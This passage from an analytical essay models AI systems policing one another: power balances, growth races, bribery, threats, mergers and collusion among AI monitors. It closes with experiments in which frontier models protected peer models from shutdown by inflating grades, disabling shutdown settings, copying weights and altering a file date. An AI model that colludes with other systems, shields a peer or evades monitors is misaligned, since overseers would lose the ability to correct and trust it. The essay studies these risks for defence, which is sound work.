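| Enforcers | Defender | 35 | 37.5 | Violators |

Strong defences therefore help enforcers prevent breaches but make it harder to end one that has succeeded. To be safe in all four cases, enforcers need more than 1.5 times the violators' strength, which means more than 37.5 points if the violators have 25.

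Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AI systems to fight partly through cyberattacks. Research suggests attackers have the advantage in cyberattacks when both sides invest little. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender invests enough to find and fix all hundred, the attack fails however hard the attacker searches. Enforcers with a lot of computing power might therefore make themselves much safer by thoroughly searching their own software for flaws before a conflict begins.

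An attacker can also use cyberattacks to capture an opponent's strength. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker could replace a population of digital minds while leaving their hardware intact, and so take over what they produce. If violators destroyed 10 of the enforcers' 35 points, the two sides would be level at 25. If the violators captured those 10 points instead, they would lead by 35 to 25, and the neutral systems would change sides.

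All this assumes that neutral systems side with the likely winner. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether states do. According to Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, conquest does not benefit a rising power if other states unite against it, but if they side with it, each conquest makes the next one easier.

Polborn and Polborn's own model gives neutral systems a reason not to join the stronger side, which is that the winner may attack them next. In this model the stronger side does not always win. A side with strength *A* defeats a side with strength *D* with probability

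*p* = *A*ᵏ ÷ (*A*ᵏ + *D*ᵏ)

where a higher *k* means that strength decides the outcome more reliably. With *k* = 2, the enforcers would beat the violators 66% of the time if the neutral systems stayed out, and with *k* = 3 they would do so 73% of the time. Whenever two parties remain, one attacks the other. Polborn and Polborn prove that if *k* is greater than 1, a third party that thinks ahead will join the weaker side or stay out, but never join the stronger side.

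The formula gives the neutral systems' chance of survival in the example if they all act as one bloc. For instance, if the bloc joins the violators and *k* is 2, it has a 78% chance of defeating the enforcers and then a 72% chance of defeating the violators, so its overall chance of survival is 56%. The last two columns differ only in that the enforcers and the neutral systems leave each other alone, while the violators still attack whoever remains.

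| Neutral systems' choice | Winner attacks them, *k* = 2 | Winner attacks them, *k* = 3 | Enforcers leave them alone, *k* = 2 | Enforcers leave them alone, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join enforcers | 51% | 58% | 90% | 96% |
| Join violators | 56% | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| Stay out | 62% | 65% | 91% | 95% |

If neutral systems expect the winner to turn on them, they never help the enforcers. At *k* = 3 they join the violators, because the violators would be easier to defeat afterwards. If they trust the enforcers to leave them alone, joining the violators becomes their worst option. So the enforcers' reputation for restraint may matter as much as their strength. An enforcer that attacked systems just for failing to endorse human rights would give the neutral 40% a good reason to side against it. These figures depend on neutral systems caring only about survival. A bloc that wanted to rule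 might take a bigger risk.

### When non-endorsers grow faster

Winning today's conflict may not be enough if the distribution of power is changing. Suppose enforcers begin with 60 units of power and non-endorsers with 40, but the enforcers grow by 25% a year and the non-endorsers by 30%. The two sides are equal after *t* years, where

60 × 1.25ᵗ = 40 × 1.30ᵗ

The enforcers lose their lead after about 10.3 years. Their share of power falls from 60% to 55% after five years, just over 50% after ten and 41% after twenty. If the growth rates were monthly instead of yearly, which is conceivable for an economy of software and robots, the enforcers would lose their lead in less than a year.

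It is doubtful that respecting the floor would cost five percentage points of growth. Suppose each side could grow by 30% a year if it reinvested everything it earned, and the enforcers instead spend part of their earnings on keeping humans alive and well. To reduce their growth to 25%, they would have to spend a sixth of their earnings. Smaller shares make a large difference:

| Share of earnings spent on humans | Enforcers' annual growth | Time until the lead is lost |
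|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 29.997% | about 17,600 years |
| 1% | 29.7% | about 175 years |
| 10% | 27% | about 17 years |
| 16.7% | 25% | about 10 years |

The 0.01% share from Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would be negligible. Early on, when the economy is small and the same power stations must supply both people and data centres, the share might be closer to 10%. It would fall as the economy grew, because the human population and its physical needs would grow far more slowly than 27% a year.

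Policing could take more resources than the floor itself. Enforcers have to spend resources on inspections, defences and spare capacity, while a non-endorser can put everything into growth and benefit from the peace that others maintain. Enforcers could also fall behind through caution. Bostrom and Shulman expect unclaimed resources, especially in space, to become much more important, and think a society with access to them could quickly dwarf one without. Enforcers that stayed on Earth to look after humans while others expanded could lose far more than five points of growth.

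Enforcers who are ahead can avoid being overtaken by slowing violators down. In the example, taking or destroying just under 4% of the violators' assets each year would cancel their advantage. In Mohseni's model, when AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than variants that share, alignment with human interests lasts only while misaligned variants are reliably sanctioned. Mohseni counts any loss as a sanction, including a developer's decision to retire a model or customers' decision to abandon it, so enforcers would not have to impose every sanction by force.

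A clever non-endorser could respect the floor for ten years, giving enforcers nothing to punish, and breach it in the eleventh. Bostrom and Shulman think a race for overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than an immediate attack that uses up many resources, and that the winner of the race could then coerce the other side with few. A non-endorser might promise never to breach the floor, but Mohseni notes, in describing the theory of conflict, that such a promise is not believable from a side that is gaining strength, since that side could demand better terms later. The side that is growing relatively weaker may therefore prefer to fight while it can still win. Enforcers in that position would have to choose between attacking systems that have done nothing wrong, which would frighten the neutral ones, and waiting until they are too weak to win. A rule agreed in advance that limits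 how much power any one system may acquire would give them a third option, because they could act when a system exceeded the limit, without waiting for it to breach the floor.

### When one developer pulls ahead

A balance could also fail within months if one developer's systems improved much faster than all the others. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other on the relevant measures of capability for the last couple of years. But Cotra warned that the same gap in time would mean a much larger gap in capability if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

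Suppose one developer is three months ahead of four equally strong rivals. If each developer's systems double in power every year, the leader is about 19% stronger than each rival and far weaker than the four combined. If they double every month, the same lead makes it eight times as strong as each rival and twice as strong as all four combined, so Grace's condition no longer holds.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how a leading system might use such an advantage. They assume that it would attack its rivals as soon as it could, and that a successful attack would disempower them permanently. The leader then becomes dominant if

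attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. A rival 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 25, before the attack comes, while one 60 days behind has not started by then. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that defences will probably take longer to prepare than attacks, and that the lag will probably be longer than the attack time. Either condition would be enough for the leader to win. A leader that prefers to trade or has limited access to the outside world might behave differently, so the model is best read as describing what a ruthless leader could do.

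Governments might prevent this by stopping the leader early. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation. The threat works only while rivals can see the project and reach its hardware, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency about data centres. The same threat would apply to anyone who tried to make enforcers dominant, because a rival state could not easily tell enforcers of human rights from weapons.

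Cotra considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but notes that a tighter race leaves them less time to make their systems safe. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Selling access would spread the leader's capability to more people, but it might not create a new power, because every customer would use copies of the same model. If that model did not endorse the floor, wider access would do little to protect humans from it.

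### Enforcers with nobody to check them

If the developer that pulls ahead has built enforcers, humans may be safe without a balance of power. The enforcers would not need neutral allies and could prevent rivals from catching up. But nobody could stop them if their values changed, if their training had failed unnoticed, or if someone at the company had secretly made them loyal to its chief executive. Cotra describes this as relying entirely on one company's AI to protect people from that same AI.

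Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many powerful systems to one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant system would then have only a 10% chance of being safe, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. They acknowledge that humans could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AI systems, and that the aligned systems need a "critical mass". A tenth may fall well short of that. If enforcers held 10% of power, violators 25% and neutral systems 65%, the neutral systems would expect the violators to win. If developers could give each system a 95% chance of endorsing the floor, a single dominant enforcer would look much more attractive.

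Peace may also be hard to keep among many powers. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several highly capable AI systems had no reason to prefer peace to seizing power, some conflict would be unavoidable. The conjecture extrapolates from a proof about a single AI facing a united humanity, and the paper acknowledges that playing AI systems against each other is difficult to formalize. Humans would not always lose such a conflict, since the enforcers might win it quickly.

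Humans could try to get some of the benefits of both arrangements by giving enforcers a majority of power but dividing them into independent groups. Suppose there are *n* equal groups with a combined share *E* of all power, and one group defects to the other side. The remaining enforcers still have a majority if

*E* × (1 − 1/*n*) > 50%

With three groups, the enforcers need more than 75% of all power to survive one defection. With ten, they need only about 56%, because each defector takes a smaller share of their power. More groups make a small majority safer, but only if they have different developers and training methods, since ten groups of copies of one model might all defect together. Each group would also have to be willing to fight other enforcers, with which it may have more in common than with the humans it protects.

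## Whether enforcers would collude with the systems they police

Dividing enforcers into independent groups protects humans only if those groups don't make deals with violators at human expense. Researchers have debated for years whether AI systems assigned to monitor one another would collude instead. Most of that debate concerns systems that place no value on human rights, so it only partly applies to enforcers that do.

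### What counts as collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes collusion as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, but notes that there is no universal definition. The parties need not communicate. Two petrol stations collude tacitly if each keeps its price high because it expects the other to do the same. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) leaves out secrecy and says that agents collude when they coordinate on an outcome that suits them but defeats the purpose of their arrangement. This definition fits mutual policing better, since an enforcer could openly betray the people it protects for its own gain.

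Collusion is easy to confuse with other things. Suppose a data centre is using so much water that a nearby town will run dry, and the enforcer responsible for the town does not shut it down. There could be several reasons:

- The enforcer accepted a share of the data centre's income. This is collusion.
- The enforcer let the data centre keep running on condition that it pipe in water from elsewhere. The town keeps its water, so this is a legitimate compromise.
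- The data centre stopped pumping and repaired the damage, and the enforcer waived the penalty. This is leniency, which may weaken deterrence but does not leave the town without water.
- The enforcer and the data centre's operator are copies of one model, and both underestimate how much water people need. This is a shared error, and neither has done the other a favour.

Collusion and shared error can look the same from outside, since in both cases the town has no water and the enforcer reports no breach. One test is to vary what the data centre can offer the enforcer, because an honest mistake would persist even if the operator had nothing to give. The remedies also differ, because a second enforcer with different training would probably catch a shared error but might ask for a bribe too.

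Collusion can also begin inside a team that is supposed to have a single goal. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, examines cases in which some members have hidden objectives, which may be encoded in a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). If a few enforcers had such objectives, violators could make deals with them.

### Yudkowsky's argument that capable systems will collude

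Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, expects sufficiently capable AI systems to cooperate against humans however cleverly humans set them against each other. The argument appears in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) and, more fully, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It rests on four premises:

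1. Capable systems with different goals still gain by cooperating, because conflict wastes resources they could share.
2. They can predict or inspect one another well enough to know who will keep a deal.
3. Humans cannot join these deals, because they cannot tell a trustworthy AI design from one that will cheat them.
4. The systems lose nothing important by leaving humans out.

Yudkowsky thinks that if all four are true, the obvious equilibrium in a world with twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

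*AGI Ruin* illustrates this with two AI systems with different goals. One secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and humans have asked it to design microscopic machines. The other secretly wants paperclips, and humans have asked it to check the designs for danger. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it can accept without the two exchanging a message. A human checker could not verify the commitment, so could not take the offer. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. The checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between them, but humans miss it.

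AI systems could scrupulously respect each other's property and still take everything humans own. An AI system that robbed humans might not lose the trust of other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares make the analogy that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief.

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which helps the children. The children also use a treasure chest to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. The danger is greatest if the children ask the sociopaths to perform a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. The sociopaths would look hardest for a way to collude just before the ritual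 was complete, because it would be their last chance. The ritual represents using AI systems to work out how to build a superintelligence that is reliably on humanity's side.

The story is persuasive about rewards, because humans cannot keep paying informers out of a fund that the informers could seize. But every adult in the story's city is a sociopath, whereas mutual policing assumes that some residents would defend the children without being paid. If a third of them would, a plotter would risk approaching a defender, and the children's safety would depend on which group was stronger.

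### Whether AI systems could read each other's minds

The second premise, that AI systems can inspect one another, can be modeled precisely as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans benefit when the AIs report each other. Suppose two AI monitors have both misbehaved, and each can report the other to humans. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 units of whatever it values. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. Each does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both should report, even though both would do better if they both kept quiet.

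The result changes if each monitor leaves the decision to a program that can read the other's code. A simple program called CliqueBot keeps quiet only if the other program is an exact copy of itself, so two CliqueBots both keep quiet. Neither monitor can gain by switching to a different program, because the other monitor's CliqueBot would report the one that switched, leaving it with at most 1 unit.

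A subtler program, DupocBot, reports unless it can prove that the other program will keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Andrew Critch and colleagues that if two DupocBots can search for long enough proofs, each can prove that the other will keep quiet, so both do. This is surprising because each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with programs that are not identical to it.

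Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread. Open-source inspectors therefore have another drawback, because violators could read exactly which deals a dishonest inspector would accept.

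Real AI systems are much harder to read than these programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so difficult that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Proofs of cooperation have worked mainly for programs written in a purpose-built language. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which are opaque even to themselves, as Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights*.

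They may not need proofs, though. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that language models playing such games wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it. An informed guess can be enough when the possible gain is large. Suppose a checker would gain 1 unit by reporting a dangerous design, and 50 if it kept quiet and the designer kept its promise. Keeping quiet would gain it more on average even if it thought the designer had only a 3% chance of keeping the promise, since 3% of 50 is 1.5. If the checker would also lose 40 units when a deal failed, because humans would find out and shut it down, it would need to be about 46% confident. Humans can therefore discourage collusion by punishing failed attempts, but only while they have the power to do so.

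### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can design groups of AI systems that will not collude. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adapts an argument from section 20 of the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. It concerns "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Some oracles would propose answers and others would look for errors or deception in them. Humans would not have to trust any single oracle as long as the oracles did not collude, which depends on these conditions:

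| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It can succeed despite some defectors | One defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | The systems have different histories or opposed goals |
| The systems communicate freely | Humans restrict communication |
| The systems deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each system makes one decision and sees little of the others |
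| All the systems know that these conditions hold | The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the right-hand column. For example, critics with different training catch more mistakes, and a model that does not change between tasks gives more stable results.

When Drexler restated the argument in a 2022 post, Yudkowsky replied that it was hubris to expect twenty much smarter entities to betray each other if they would all do better by cooperating, and that they might well find a strategy no human had thought of. Drexler answered that a claim as strong as "all such systems will collude" needed an explicit argument, which Yudkowsky had not given. Drexler claims only that there are some arrangements in which the systems would not collude, so finding one in which they would does not refute him.

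Yudkowsky accepted that such arrangements are possible in principle but doubted that current training methods could produce them in very capable systems. Even if weaker systems did not collude, humans would need a way to use them to stop stronger systems that arrived six months later. Drexler proposed having the weaker systems plan and build strong defences in advance, while the defenders still controlled most resources. Yudkowsky preferred a single AI system that thought only about a narrow engineering problem to a group that spied on each other, because spies have to think about minds and deception.

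Drexler has the stronger logical argument, but people who rely on mutual policing need more than proof that a safe arrangement is possible. They have to build one and know that they have succeeded. Mutual policing also can't easily avoid Yudkowsky's worry about spies, because an enforcer that never thinks about deception will be easy to deceive.

### Numbers and variety

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests several of Drexler's conditions in a market experiment. AI agents set prices for competing sellers over as many as 1,000 rounds. Collusion means keeping prices above the level that competition would produce. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they could not talk to each other. All were language models instructed to value long-term profit, except one seller in the last two rows, which used a much simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error.

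| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 22% |
| Three copies | 36% |
| Four copies | 11% |
| Five copies | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Two copies, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A language model and a trial-and-error learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a trial-and-error learner that is still learning | 8% |

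More sellers, restricted information and different algorithms all weakened collusion, broadly as Drexler would predict, though three sellers kept prices higher than two did. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model came to lead and the smaller one followed. An enforcer might similarly follow a stronger violator. Collusion between the language model and the trial-and-error learner failed because the learner could not interpret the model's attempts to cooperate. Enforcers could not easily gain the same protection, since they have to understand the systems they police. The models were small by current standards, so more capable ones might collude in groups larger than five.

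Some researchers accept that a large, carefully designed ensemble could resist collusion, but think two unconstrained systems would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough. Larger groups find it harder to organize a plot, as Katja Grace argued about takeovers. If each of twenty systems independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is only about 12%. Similar training weakens this protection because the systems may share flaws. If there is also a 20% chance that a shared flaw makes every system join, the chance that all twenty join rises to about 30%, and adding more systems can never bring it below 20%.

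One honest oracle can stop a plot by warning humans, who can then switch the others off. Once humans have lost that power, one honest enforcer among twenty can still give a warning, but there may be nobody strong enough to act on it. Violators would then need to win over only enough enforcers to defeat the rest. Enforcers also deal with the same systems repeatedly, communicate widely and know a great deal about their situation, which makes collusion easier. Drexler's conditions would therefore be most useful early on, while humans can still respond to a warning.

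### Training systems not to collude

*On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explores collusion with a small example. Every day, two AI agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1 point. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 point and the thief loses 2. Interfering always earns a point, so it seems that neither agent will steal.

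But if each agent can commit to interfering only if the other does, both can steal a cookie every day. Banning such commitments would not be enough if the agents meet repeatedly. An agent that breaks the truce gets 2 points that day, 1 from its own theft and 1 from stopping the other's, but nothing afterwards if neither dares to steal again. An agent that keeps the truce gets 1 point a day, which adds up to more on average if each day there is a better than even chance that the game will continue. Christiano then rules out repeated meetings, communication and knowledge of each other's reasoning, and finds that agents might still collude if one could simulate the other.

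Christiano nevertheless doubted that ordinary training would produce such behaviour. The standard method makes many small changes to a system, keeping those that would have improved its score in the situations it faced. A system that let a theft pass would have scored higher by stopping it, so training pushes it towards stopping thefts, even if a truce would earn more in the long run. A mathematical guarantee of this kind exists for a simplified class of systems, but Christiano acknowledged that training more complicated systems might produce an agent that has its own goals and colludes to achieve them.

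The reassurance applies to systems that try to get each separate action right. Christiano advised against relying on several systems with conflicting long-term goals, because he expected them to pursue some mixture of those goals. That might be acceptable if one of them shared human values, but the mixture would be hard to predict. Enforcers that endorse the human rights floor have a long-term goal, since they care what happens to humans in the future. They could protect humans in situations that nobody trained them for, but, unlike a simple alarm, they would have something to bargain over.

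### Why rational systems can fail to make a deal

Even systems that want to collude have to agree on terms. Assadi notes that in bargaining theory, the two main obstacles to agreement between perfectly rational parties are private information and weak commitment. Greater intelligence does not automatically remove either.

Suppose an enforcer that cares little about the floor would ignore a breach for any bribe above 4 units. The breach is worth either 10 or 5 units to the violator, with equal probability, and only the violator knows which. If the enforcer asks for just under 5, the violator always agrees, and the enforcer gains about 1. If it asks for just under 10, the violator agrees only half the time, but the enforcer gains about 6 when it does, for an average of about 3. The enforcer should therefore ask for nearly 10. The deal will then fail half the time, even though both would have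 gained from a bribe of 4.5.

Weak commitment is an obstacle to collusion because one side usually has to act first, and neither can go to court to enforce an illegal bargain. If the enforcer ignores the breach before being paid, the violator can refuse to pay. If the violator pays first, the enforcer can still stop the breach.

Yudkowsky and Soares would expect AI systems to solve both problems by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third system they trust. Assadi expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans do, but not perfectly. Sharing their weights would not make neural networks fully understandable, and a jointly built system might contain a hidden weakness. This makes collusion less certain but not unlikely, and humans would be unwise to rely on the enforcers failing to reach a deal.

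### What changes when an enforcer endorses the floor

An enforcer that endorses the floor loses something when it lets a breach happen. Suppose humans hold 10 units of resources and a violator wants to take them. Stopping the violator would cost the enforcer 2 units, and the violator can offer it any share of the 10. If the enforcer values the floor at *V* and the bribe is *b*, it will refuse the bribe and enforce the floor if

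*V* − 2 > *b*

The violator can offer up to 10, so an enforcer that weighs the floor as one value among others is safe from bribery only if *V* is greater than 12.

| Value the enforcer places on the floor | Bribe needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The enforcer does nothing, because acting would cost it 2 |
| 5 | Just over 3 | The violator pays and keeps almost 7 |
| 11 | Just over 9 | The violator pays and keeps almost 1 |
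| 15 | Just over 13 | The violator cannot afford it |

The enforcer that values the floor at 11 cares about it more than about everything humans own, yet it still accepts a bribe to betray them. If it might lose the fight, it would have to value the floor even more to refuse. With a 60% chance of success, it would refuse every possible bribe only if it valued the floor at more than 20.

More enforcers make bribery more expensive. If any of four enforcers could stop the breach alone and each valued the floor at 5, the violator would have to pay each of them more than 3. The total would be more than 12, and the violator has only 10 to give. With three such enforcers, the total would be just over 9, so the violator could still bribe all three.

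A violator might also offer something an enforcer values for moral reasons. It could offer to feed two thousand starving people if the enforcer let it kill one thousand others. An enforcer that only added up lives might accept, although the floor exists to rule out such trades.

If an enforcer treats the human rights floor as a constraint, the size of a bribe doesn't affect its choice. It first rules out every option that sacrifices the floor for some other benefit, then chooses the best of those that remain. The constraint has to forbid the enforcer from taking payment to ignore others' breaches as well as from committing its own, since otherwise it could accept a bribe without violating the constraint.

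A constraint on the enforcer cannot require it to prevent every breach regardless of the consequences, because two breaches may happen at once, and some attempts to stop them would fail or kill more people than they saved. A workable constraint would let the enforcer consider the danger to humans and its own chance of success, but not anything a violator offers it for leaving people unprotected. Similarly, judges may consider how long a trial might last, but not how much the defendant would pay for an acquittal.

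Enforcers that cannot be bribed may also influence systems that do not care about the floor. Glass ran a tournament in which players took turns deciding whether to split 60 units with a powerless partner or keep them all. Each player's strategy was a written document, and a language model read both players' documents to decide what the player in charge would do. A strategy called Chivalry treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. In terms of Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Chivalry does count the person who takes the hen's eggs as a thief.

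With the payoffs Glass used, exploiting defenceless players was worthwhile only if there were more than about five of them for every protector. Against 20 protectors, an exploiter would need at least 102 victims. All the players in the tournament had equal resources, whereas humans might eventually own only a tiny part of the economy. Violators would then gain little by robbing them and could lose much more if enforcers refused to trade. Another strategy in the tournament also punished exploiters, but it took from anyone who shared with them, including players who shared with everyone. Enforcers following that rule would punish some of the people they were supposed to protect.

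### Small concessions, threats and deception

An enforcer that refuses every bribe could still give way gradually. Suppose it values the floor at 15, would lose 2 by stopping a violation, and faces a violator who takes 1% of what the floor protects at a time. Each taking is worth only 0.15 to the enforcer, so it would let all one hundred happen without a bribe, even though it would have fought a single attempt to take everything. It would act only if the violator took more than about 13% at once. Enforcers can avoid this by adding up losses over time or by defending a precise line, such as a minimum amount of water per person. A constraint needs the same precision, because a violator could otherwise stretch a vague idea like "enough to live on" a little further each year.

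A violator might also use threats. Hammond and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems could extort others, for example by hacking a system to limit its resources. Suppose the violator offers the enforcer a bribe of 10 units and threatens it with a loss of 4 if it intervenes. The enforcer would then have to value the floor at more than 16 to intervene anyway. Threats against humans are harder to resist, because they work best on an enforcer that cares about people. A violator might say it will destroy two towns unless the enforcer lets it take one.

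Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can be used to defend against threats as well as to make them, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists. If violators know that an enforcer will never give in, they gain nothing by threatening it. But they have to believe this. If a violator doesn't and carries out its threat, humans are harmed because the enforcer refused to give in. The easiest way to convince violators may be to let them inspect the enforcer's mind, but the same openness could help a less committed enforcer collude with them.

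Deceiving an enforcer, for example by forging evidence that the victims consented, may be easier than corrupting it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI monitors may not be smart enough to understand every trick, and that monitors that are smart enough may betray humans. Endorsement addresses the risk of betrayal, because humans can more safely make an enforcer very intelligent if it really values their rights. Keeping enforcers ignorant and isolated, as Drexler suggests for oracles, would make collusion harder but deception easier. How much an enforcer should know therefore depends on how confident humans are that it endorses the floor.

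### Merging with the other side

AI systems might also avoid the difficulties of bargaining by merging into a single system. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working towards its goals. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AI systems than to companies, because AI systems could create a third system to pursue their combined goals.

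A merger could destroy the floor even if nobody intended to betray humans. Suppose an enforcer values the floor at 15, so it would never take the humans' 10 units of resources. It then merges with a system that places no value on the floor, and their successor weights the enforcer's values at 60% and the other system's at 40%. If both systems value resources equally, the successor values the humans' 10 units at 10 but the floor at only 9, so it takes them.

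The weights might also change over time. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two parties with different beliefs about the world who build a machine to serve them both. Critch proved that if neither party can do better by its own estimate without making the other worse off, the machine must gradually favour whichever party's beliefs better predict what it observes. Suppose humans and digital minds start with equal weight, and each month the digital minds assign a 90% probability to what the machine goes on to observe, while the humans assign 60%. The digital minds' weight relative to the humans' grows by half each month, and after ten months the humans' share has fallen to 1.7%. Humans might accept these terms at the start because they expect their own beliefs to prove more accurate.

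A careful enforcer would insist that any successor treat the floor as a constraint, so that changing the weights could not affect it. Systems that don't endorse the floor might agree if humans held very little, since they would give up almost nothing. But in Critch's model, both parties might later think they could gain by trading the constraint away, and the successor would have to refuse.

Humans could forbid enforcers to merge with any other system. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argues that an AI system that lets humans correct it or shut it down seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. This incompatibility would keep enforcers separate from most violators, but if merging brings large advantages, it would also leave enforcers weaker than systems that are free to merge. Enforcers might then want to give up human control in order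 to keep protecting humans. Humans would have to decide whether to allow this, and they couldn't check what the merged system would value.

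## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems judging one another

The arguments about collusion mostly concern AI systems more capable than any that exist. But current models already grade, monitor and investigate one another, so researchers can test whether a model will judge another honestly when doing so would lead to the other's shutdown.

### Models that protect a peer

Peer-preservation means a model acts against its instructions to keep another model from being shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for it: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, the Flash and Pro versions of Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model played an office assistant at a fictional company and received one of six routine tasks. If the model followed its instructions,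 the company would lose or shut down another AI agent, the model's "peer".

| Task | Result of following instructions | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's financial results | The peer made a loss, and the lowest grade means shutdown | Giving a better grade |
| Score twenty of the peer's answers | The peer falls below the pass mark and is shut down | Inflating the score |
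| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Turning the shutdown off |
| Score the answers and carry out the shutdown | The model shuts the peer down itself | Sparing the peer more often when told that nobody is watching |
| Move recent files off a server that is about to close | The peer's weights are too old to move and disappear | Moving them anyway |
| Clear a server | The peer's weights disappear | Copying them elsewhere |

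The models also had a record of their past dealings with the peer. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the three versions of this record. In each, the two agents had played 47 rounds of games that test trust, including 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The games were unrelated to the office task. A good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, and the pair had cooperated in 14 of the 15 prisoner's dilemma rounds. A neutral peer scored 5.2, with cooperation in 7 rounds, and a bad peer scored 2.1, with cooperation in 2.

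Potter and colleagues found that all eight models protected their peers in some way. They did so more for peers that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%, though rates were typically lower. They also protected peers they recognized as uncooperative, and they became more protective of themselves when a peer was present.

The researchers measured grade inflation as the increase over a baseline in which nobody had mentioned a shutdown, to separate protection of a peer from ordinary grading errors. If a model gave an undeserved pass 10% of the time in the baseline and 40% of the time when a failing grade meant shutdown, its rate would be 30%. The test for whether a model behaves differently when unwatched works similarly, so a model that spared its peer just as often under supervision would score zero.

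The researchers did not prompt the models to protect anyone. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the models learned about the peer from documents they came across during the task. As a reason for caution, the same article notes that Google DeepMind had traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. That explanation fits these experiments less well, because the assigned goal favoured shutting the peer down. Still, a model that finds a trust score in its memory might reasonably assume that somebody wants it to consider the score.

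Some of the behaviour also has an innocent explanation, since a careful employee might copy anyone's large and expensive file before wiping a server. But the peer's weights were worth the same to the company whether or not the peer had been cooperative, so their value cannot explain why models did more for cooperative ones. The follow-up also reproduced the behaviour in two ordinary programs for running AI agents. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the date on its peer's file so that the file would qualify for the move. Its final report disclosed the change and gave the peer's high trust score as the reason.

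An enforcer that behaved like this would undermine deterrence. In the earlier example, a breach worth 10 units carried a 30% chance of punishment, so the sanction had to exceed 33. If enforcers covered up half of the breaches they traced, the chance of punishment would fall to 15% and the sanction would have to exceed 67. If they covered up 99%, it would have to exceed 3,300. Fortune reports that the researchers similarly feared AI agents might become reluctant to report failures or recommend shutdowns.

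The peer also offered nothing in return. Private information and weak commitment can prevent two systems from agreeing on a bribe, but they would not have stopped these models, which needed no agreement. A violator might therefore get lenient treatment just by having been pleasant to work with, which nobody could call a bribe. Behaving well for 47 rounds of a game is also easy compared with providing the bribes in the earlier examples.

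### Whether the leniency is loyalty to AI

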